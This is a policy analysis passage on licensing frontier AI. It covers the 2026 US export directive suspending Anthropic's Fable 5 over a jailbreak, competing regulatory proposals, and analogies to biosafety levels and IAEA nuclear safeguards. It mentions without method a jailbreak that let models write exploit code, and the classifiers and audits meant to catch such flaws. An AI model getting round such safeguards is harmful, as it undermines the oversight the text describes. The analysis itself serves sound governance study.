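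Many outsiders thought the companies needed permission in practice, an arrangement known as de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step did. In Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, describes an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called it a "backdoor licensing regime".

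The official's description is wrong for Anthropic. The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to China. The requirement covered access by foreigners, so in principle Anthropic could still have served Americans without a licence, but it had no quick way to separate them from its other users. Section 3(c) did not prevent this, because it limits only what its own section of the order authorises, and the department was relying on export law.

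The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and a source told Axios that the company had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. This is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't only reacting to what happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI had planned an open launch and said publicly that government review was not how it wanted to release models. Axios' source also said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had gone ahead anyway, but its managers could hardly have ignored that two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had taken a rival's product off the market within hours.

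### Is using a model an export?

The letter to Anthropic may also have exceeded the department's powers. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's parameters would probably count as an export. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

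The government could reply that a foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also, with difficulty, work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude that version.

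Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's position more plausible. An answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might itself be controlled technology. But that would justify controls only on dangerous answers, whereas the letter covered the whole model. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted the existing law covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

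R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises the practical objection that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were the chokepoint in this case, and the ban took effect by midnight, but a similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model.

### The June measures as a licence

Suspected hacking ability triggered both interventions. Most of the blueprints' thresholds depend on the size of a training run, but neither intervention did. Axios' source said the government acted on GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Fable 5 had that capability too, and the government intervened when it learned of a flaw in the model's safeguards. The June order's classified tests might eventually make the trigger more consistent. Secret tests are harder for a developer to train for, but they also make it harder to predict whether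 its next model will cross the threshold.

It is harder to say who decided. Under the June order, the director of the NSA determines which models are covered, after consulting several other officials. In practice, Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and CAISI did much of the testing. *Fable 6*, a commentary on the restoration of access, argued that CAISI, not political staff, should make such decisions, and noted that CAISI had thought well of Fable 5's original safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's technical experts saw much less reason for alarm than its political leaders did.

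The government published no criteria. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit code, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government could easily have checked the other companies' models. If the result is right, a consistent regulator would have had to withdraw those models too or leave Fable 5 available. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

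Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little skill to turn into a real attack, or was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. The scale could give officials a stated reason to act, although it would constrain the same companies that are drafting it.

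Neither company had a formal route of appeal. Anthropic negotiated with the Commerce Department and White House officials, and Lutnick joined one session by phone from the G7 summit in France. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was fighting Anthropic in court over the department's decision to label the company a risk to military supply chains. That dispute doesn't show that the export directive was a punishment, and Anthropic could not show that it was without published reasons or a neutral body to review them. Their absence also made it hard for the government to show that the directive had another purpose.

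Access to Mythos 5, the less protected model, was restored first. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. All the partners were American organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. The general public, in the United States and abroad, regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

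The order makes sense if the aim was to help defenders repair important systems, since Mythos 5 is the more useful version for that. In effect the government was licensing customers, and OpenAI's preview worked in much the same way, as the company submitted names and officials gave feedback. *Fable 6* pointed out that an approved company could use a restricted model itself but not build a product on it for others, which might push security start-ups towards Chinese models. The Center for American Progress imagined the government approving one political party's committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other party's, all in secret.

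The release from controls also came with conditions, much as a licence would. The department dropped the licence requirement in exchange for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for official tests. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), a much vaguer standard than resistance to jailbreaks.

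An international certifier could confirm that the United States was able to stop a release, which many countries could not do to a company this size, but it would have no written standard to check the decision against.

### What would replace the improvised system

Anthropic objected to the procedure. Its statement of 12 June accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a process days earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block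 or reverse the release. It could not use this power for any other purpose, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the accompanying legislative framework, adds the thresholds. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold as ControlAI's training licence, but only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $400 million in revenue and an $800 million research budget would be exempt whatever it trained. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. The framework is slightly more flexible on timing than Amodei's essay, since it would let governments begin with a lighter approach. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress later in the year would have required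 the government to prove its case in court before blocking a model.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July. The paper proposes starting with a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds and a federal agency oversees. The new body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

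The later stage of this plan is in effect a release licence, with an industry-funded body assessing the models. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on its board, and expects it to develop tests that the companies have not seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. He hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026 and said he was hearing "very positive" things from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He also hopes it will lead to shared international standards, which is the aim of Altman's proposed forum.

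The administration chose a weaker measure, a set of voluntary safety commitments that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A plan for technical controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons is due the same day, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also mentions January dates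 for reviews by company boards.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Each company will hire its own auditor, and good auditors may be scarce. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that a private market for independent safety checks does not yet exist, so the government should do the checking at first. The group also says that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. The December deadlines will at least show whether the companies can find auditors and how much access those auditors get.

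Congress had three main proposals before it in early December, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a true licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for harm their models cause others through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and several generations of models could come out in that time at the 2026 pace.

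| | Who decides | What brings a model under review | Power to refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Commerce Department and White House | Suspected hacking ability | Export licence for Anthropic; a request to OpenAI |
| Amodei's agency | Government, using outside tests | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, from a large developer | Can block or reverse it |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Benchmark scores | None at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market |
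| September commitments | The companies, with auditors they hire | Being one of the six signatories' models | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department regulator | Federal evaluation | Can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Planned release of an advanced model | Release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department regulator | Evaluation from inside the company | Can block a dangerous model |

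Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act require the government to find a reason to stop a release, whereas the MONITOR Act holds the release until the government approves it. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain or the regulator is short of staff, because delay favours the developer under the first two proposals and holds it back under the MONITOR Act. The congressional proposals would also put the new regulator in the department that sent the June letter. The Center for American Progress wants any law to require disclosure when the government restricts a model, to let developers go to court, and perhaps to let Congress overrule the decision.

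These proposals deal mainly with release, whereas ControlAI would license training and Aguirre would cap it. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown and the SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth are partial exceptions. Chatham House similarly criticizes the June measures for doing nothing to slow development itself. The proposals also mostly separate frontier models from the rest with a single dividing line, rather than setting several tiers with increasing duties. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he does not set a threshold for them.

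Even a good system of approval before release might not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. In the weeks before launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. A regulator with those results would probably have approved the model, and the Amazon report would still have arrived a few days later. The law would then need rules on how serious a new flaw must be to suspend an approval, how long the developer has to fix it, and whether customers keep access in the meantime. Amodei's plan includes the power to reverse a release, and Hassabis's would have laboratories work with the standards body on critical flaws found afterwards, but neither proposal sets a deadline for repairs or specifies who may keep using the model during them.

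## Biosafety: four laboratory levels and no international licence

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had no published scale for rating their danger. Laboratories that handle microbes have had one since 1984, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first published a joint safety manual. The current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, sets out four biosafety levels (BSL), on which Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels in 2023.

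### The four levels

Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Suitable work | Equipment and building | Staff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Open bench, sink, lab coats and gloves | Trained in the procedures they carry out | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease | Restricted access; a ventilated safety cabinet for work that splashes or makes fine droplets | Trained to handle pathogens | *Salmonella* |
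| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | All handling of infectious material in a cabinet; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inwards | Trained for potentially lethal pathogens | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| BSL-4 | Microbes that often kill and have few or no treatments | Sealed cabinets or air-fed suits; an isolated building or zone; filtered air, sterilised waste and a shower on the way out | Specialists trained for extremely hazardous microbes | Ebola virus |

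Before a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory opens, and at least once a year afterwards, the operator must confirm that the airflow and other safety systems work. If an unfamiliar microbe closely resembles one that needs BSL-4, staff handle it at BSL-4 until they have enough evidence to move it to another level. A similar default would help with Aguirre's tiers, since a developer may not know before training which tier a model will fall into.

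The examples are only typical. The trade magazine Lab Manager explains that a risk assessment determines the level, so the same microbe can need different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. A technician can prepare a tuberculosis patient's sample at BSL-2 if the work makes no fine droplets, but growing the bacteria in quantity requires BSL-3.

### Permission to hold a pathogen

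A biosafety level describes precautions, and meeting it doesn't give a laboratory permission to do anything. The CDC and NIH manual is advice unless a law, grant or contract makes it binding. Permission comes from national law, and in the United States the main source is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer the dangerous microbes and toxins on the programme's list must register first. The tuberculosis bacterium is not on the list, so a laboratory working with it can need BSL-3 precautions without needing to register.

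An applicant describes its facility and lists the regulated agents it wants and each person who will have access to them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's guide to the application form. The FBI checks those people, and officials may inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which lasts up to three years. Clinical laboratories have exemptions, so a hospital that finds anthrax in a patient's blood has not broken the law, provided it reports the find and then hands over or destroys the sample. Each transfer between laboratories needs advance authorisation, even if a scientist delivers the package by hand.

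The law calls this registration, but officials can refuse or withdraw it, which makes it a licence in the sense used for AI.

In 2010 President Obama ordered a review to identify the riskiest agents on the select agent list. This led to a stricter category called Tier 1. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) reserves it for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. Tier 1 includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin. A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess each person's suitability before granting access, and keep monitoring them afterwards. It must also hold annual insider-threat briefings, which teach staff to notice and report suspicious behaviour.

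Biosafety levels mainly address accidents and Tier 1, the strictest tier, addresses theft and misuse, so the tier and the biosafety level have to be separate. Botulinum toxin, for example, is in Tier 1 because a small amount could kill many people, yet staff can do most routine work with it at BSL-2, since it doesn't spread from person to person.

### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a laboratory manual that many countries have used in writing national codes. Earlier editions sorted microbes into four risk groups and laboratories into four levels. Many readers took this to mean that a microbe in risk group 3 always needed a BSL-3 laboratory. WHO called this a "misconception" in a draft of the fourth edition, because the danger also depends on the procedure and the competence of the people doing it.

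The fourth edition, published in 2020, therefore asks each laboratory to assess the planned work and choose precautions to match. One reason was money. WHO said when it announced the manual that this flexibility makes better use of limited resources, and gave COVID-19 as an example. Growing live virus is much more dangerous than running a rapid test, though both involve the same pathogen. If every test had required a BSL-3 laboratory, many hospitals could not have tested their patients.

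The new edition kept some grading. According to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* from ABSA, the American biosafety professionals' association, the old material on BSL-2 and BSL-3 now comes under "heightened control measures", and BSL-4 has become "maximum containment measures". A laboratory doing intermediate work can choose among the heightened measures, so it gains much more freedom from the change than a laboratory that handles Ebola.

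Most AI licensing plans use training compute as the old manual used the risk group. Compute is fixed for a given model, so a regulator that relied on it alone would treat a closely monitored service and an open-weight release of the same model alike. The WHO's experience suggests using compute to decide who must submit an assessment, and using the assessment to set the duties. Regulators could then also adapt more easily to new training methods, because they could change their judgement of one project without rewriting the whole scale.

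Case-by-case assessment depends on honest and competent assessors. Laboratory workers have a personal reason to be careful, since they are usually the first people a pathogen infects. An AI developer saves money if it rates its own model as low-risk, and most of the harm from a mistake may fall on other people. Assessments are also harder to audit than fixed levels. An inspector can check doors and filters against a list in a day, but two good laboratories may choose different precautions for the same test, so the inspector has to judge their reasoning. That would be a serious drawback for an international certifier comparing many countries.

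### Maximum-containment laboratories

No country needs an outside body's permission to open a BSL-4 laboratory. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) reports that the number of these laboratories in operation, under construction or planned rose from 59 to 69 in two years. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* puts the number of existing laboratories at 51, which leaves about 18 that were not yet open.

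Of the 59 BSL-4 laboratories counted in 2021, 25 were in Europe, 14 in North America, 13 in Asia, 4 in Australia and 3 in Africa, according to ACSH's *Every Picture Tells a Story*. Most of the new construction is in Asia, and India alone had announced four more by 2023, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. About three-quarters of the working laboratories are in cities, where an escaped microbe could spread quickly.

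The Global Biolabs project scored 27 countries on how well they oversee their existing or planned BSL-4 laboratories. Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven* reports that only seven countries received a "good" overall score. Countries generally had stronger rules against accidents than against theft, and scored lowest on overseeing research that someone could misuse. Filippa Lentzos, one of the project's leaders, said that many of the Asian countries building these laboratories scored poorly. In 2021, only three of the 23 countries then counted had any national oversight of research with both civilian and military uses.

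The Global Health Security Index gave high marks to about a quarter of these countries in 2021, but a high score is modest evidence of safety. According to SciTechDaily, the index measures whether countries have laws, agencies, policies and training. It does not measure whether inspectors visit laboratories. Aviation audits found staffing and continuing surveillance weaker than most other areas, so laboratory oversight may well be worse in practice than the scores suggest.

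Much less is known about BSL-3 laboratories, which are far more common. Georgetown University's CSET found no comprehensive list of them, so its *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* relied on a search of scientific papers for mentions of BSL-3 laboratories. This method misses laboratories that publish nothing. An AI scheme with a low compute threshold could have similar trouble finding facilities, such as the 100-chip data centres in ControlAI's plan.

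### Smallpox

The closest thing to an international licence in biosafety covers only variola, the virus that causes smallpox. After the WHO's campaign to eradicate the disease, dozens of laboratories destroyed or gave up their samples. Only the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk, may now keep the live virus. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research on it. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that a 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member countries vote, requires inspectors to visit both sites every two years and their reports to be available to the public.

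WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 inspections from 2009 to May 2026, eight in Atlanta and seven at VECTOR. Inspections have fallen behind schedule, most of all at VECTOR, which had none between February 2019 and October 2023. Still, inspectors returned to Russia in 2023, the year it suspended the New START nuclear treaty, and again in November 2025. This is mildly encouraging for agreements between rival powers, though storing smallpox virus matters far less to either country than its nuclear weapons or AI companies do.

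The most recent visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, found nothing that needed immediate correction, but WHO (2026) asked for a plan to address lesser issues. The inspectors' powers are limited. The report on a 2017 visit (WHO, 2017) states that the CDC remains responsible for keeping the virus safe, and asks for an action plan within 30 days. If the CDC ignored such a request, other governments could complain, but the WHO could not shut down the laboratory.

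Inspectors also see only the places they know about. In 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox that had sat there for decades. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* reports that neither agency involved had made any one person responsible for the room and its contents. The United States had therefore been breaking the two-site rule by accident, even though it strongly supported the agreement. Inspectors would have even more trouble finding samples that a government had hidden on purpose.

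### American rules on risky experiments in 2026

Select-agent rules mainly govern who may hold a pathogen. Separate rules cover experiments that could make one more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, and the NIH began terminating or suspending projects the following month. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the earlier rules in what it describes as a shift from lists to risk.

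The policy bars federal money for research likely to have any of seven outcomes, if the result could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or avoid detection, making it spread or survive better, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more vulnerable to it, and recreating an extinct agent. Research that only might have such an outcome can go ahead after review, so the policy resembles an AI regime that bans development above a certain level of risk and requires a licence for the tier below.

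Before applying for money, scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps weigh the risks and benefits, and an independent government body then makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. This body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no danger. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the banned definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to do so, both the scientist and the institution can lose federal funding for up to five years.

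These powers depend on federal funding. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and the government would need new legislation to stop all such research.

Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks, as reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The earlier policy used lists of microbes, which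 could miss new dangers but let scientists check whether a microbe was covered.

Agencies had until 17 November to tell institutions how the policy would work. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the NIH's suspect projects as paused until the agency set its own requirements. An AI law that banned a vaguely defined category before guidance was written could similarly halt harmless projects for months.

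The NIH has also drafted a wider biosafety policy, which was still under consideration in November. Its present guidelines cover genetic engineering, and the draft would extend them to other work with biohazards. Under the draft, who makes a decision would depend on the hazard (NIH, 2026). One member of a local safety committee could approve some low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf. The committee itself would have to approve weaker containment for a microbe in risk group 2, and an institution requesting this for the first time for group 3 or 4 would have to ask the NIH. At present the NIH must approve every such reduction in containment.

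### What carries over to AI

Matching duties to hazard should work for AI much as it does in laboratories. A national regulator could let its staff approve routine training runs and reserve its senior board for the largest, as the NIH draft does with experiments. The split between biosafety levels and Tier 1 is useful too. A model that reliably follows instructions but is very good at hacking might need few precautions against accidents but strong protection against theft. Using a single set of tiers for both would tend to put one of them at the wrong level.

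Inspection before work starts also carries over to AI, at least for the building. An inspector can test a data centre's locks, computing logs and shutdown controls before a training run begins, but this reveals little about what the model will be able to do. A developer starting a large run is closer to a scientist altering a virus without being sure of the result than to one storing a known virus such as Ebola. Biosafety rules are least settled for that kind of alteration. The American duty to stop and report within 24 hours would be worth copying. Developers would test a model at intervals during training and halt if it showed an ability their licence did not cover.

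A list of known agents would not work for AI. Ebola virus will be about as dangerous next year as it is now, so American officials can review their list every two years. In AI, dozens of new models may pass a threshold in that time, and nobody can list a model that does not exist yet. Regulators would have to test models' capabilities instead. Governments also could not rely on research grants for leverage, since private money pays for most frontier training.

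Biosafety rules for physical sites are only a partial guide to regulating AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, so a rule tied to the site can work at that stage. But once a thief or the developer has spread the parameters, they can't be confined to known sites, as smallpox stocks are to two laboratories. Biology is starting to have this problem as well, because a laboratory can order DNA made from a published sequence. The United States is responding by controlling the suppliers. From July 2027, researchers with federal grants must buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow the government's screening rules, and from October 2027 the same will apply to benchtop machines that make it. Plan A would put a similar check on sales of AI chips. A DNA company can compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens, but an order for chips doesn't show what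 the customer will train on them, so Nvidia can check only who the customer is.

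## Nuclear material: graded controls, national licences and international inspection

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority do the dangerous work in atomic energy itself and license countries to do the rest. By contrast, any government can open a maximum-containment laboratory without foreign approval. The proposal was the first detailed plan to divide a powerful technology into tiers and put the top one under international control, and it failed within a year. A looser system eventually took its place, in which countries license their own plants and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them. Proposals to regulate AI internationally usually take this system as their model.

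### The plan of 1946

The plan came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, was their physicist, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining uranium, turning it into bomb material, and building the weapon. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. A bomb-maker must either enrich the uranium, which means raising that share, or use a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium.

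An Atomic Development Authority would have run the uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-making reactors, and countries would have been barred from research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, with hospitals and laboratories free to use radioactive tracers. Small research reactors would need a licence and occasional visits, and power reactors would need closer supervision. The Authority would lease out the reactor fuel and arrange the licences with governments, not companies.

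Lilienthal's group expected this monopoly to make cheating easier to spot. If nobody else may mine uranium, any other mine an inspector finds is a violation, regardless of what the miners intend. A ceiling on AI training compute has the same advantage. A run above 10²⁷ FLOP would break Aguirre's rules whatever its purpose, whereas an inspector at a licensed run has to judge whether the developer is meeting the licence conditions.

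The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to do its own research so that it would be the first to know. They had already misplaced part of the line, because their plan would have put plutonium-fuelled power stations in the licensed tier. Licensed reactors were to use "denatured" fuel, mixed with other forms of the same element to make it unusable in bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that people believed in denaturing at the time but that it is not technically possible. Dilution gives some protection with uranium, since a thief would have to enrich it again, but almost any mixture of plutonium can be made to explode.

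### Why it failed

Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) added penalties for offences such as running a dangerous project without a licence, and no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the process would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would therefore have revealed secrets while the United States could still easily back out.

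Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, so it went no further.

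Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States, which was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, refused to give up its bombs until adequate controls existed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda by mid-1946.

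The argument about who moves first would come up again in any AI agreement between a leader and a follower. Plan A's simultaneous inspections would avoid the worst imbalance in Baruch's version. But the leader would still have to give up its lead, and in 1946 neither side came close to making such a sacrifice.

### Licences at home, inspectors from Vienna

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna four years later. Its main task comes from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept "safeguards", the agency's checks on all their nuclear material.

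A national regulator decides whether a company may build and run a reactor, and the IAEA has no part in that decision. The government sends the agency the plant's design and keeps accounts of the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The agency's inspectors check the accounts by measuring and sampling the material. They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. If their measurements don't match the accounts, they ask the government for an explanation.

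In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and similar checks in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. In 2024, by its own count, its checks covered more than 1,300 sites. This system is far more intensive than ICAO's aviation audits.

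The IAEA's budget is modest. Its *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* sets the regular operating budget at €436.1 million, which has to cover inspections as well as work on subjects such as reactor safety, medicine and farming. Members do not always pay on time. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the European Union complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, was still outstanding.

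An AI agency's workload would depend mainly on its lowest threshold. The world's roughly 20 million frontier chips could fill at most 2,000 data centres of 10,000 chips each, which is not many more sites than the IAEA already covers. At ControlAI's licensing threshold of about 100 chips, there could be up to 200,000 sites.

### How much material matters

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if the same material is in used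 fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

National authorities use a different scale to decide how heavily an owner must guard material against thieves. The IAEA recommends three categories, and many countries have written them into law. For fresh material, the boundaries are:

| Material | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | 2 kg or more |
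| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | 5 kg or more |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg | 10 kg or more | |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to under 10% | 10 kg or more | | |

The owner keeps category III material in an area with controlled access, category II material behind a guarded barrier, and category I material in a second secure area inside that barrier. Used fuel may move down one category because its radiation makes it very hard to steal.

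Category I begins at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. It makes sense to guard these smaller amounts closely because a thief might steal from several places to collect enough for a bomb. Unlike compute thresholds for AI, both scales take account of quality as well as quantity. A kilogram of uranium can be harmless or very dangerous depending on its enrichment, which a laboratory can measure directly, but nobody can measure in advance what a training run will produce.

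### Lighter and stricter agreements

Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most normal safeguards. To qualify, a country must have less than about a kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent, and less than ten tonnes of natural uranium. The original version suspended most of the agency's inspection rights, so the agency could not easily check whether a country still qualified. Saudi Arabia kept this version while building its first research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

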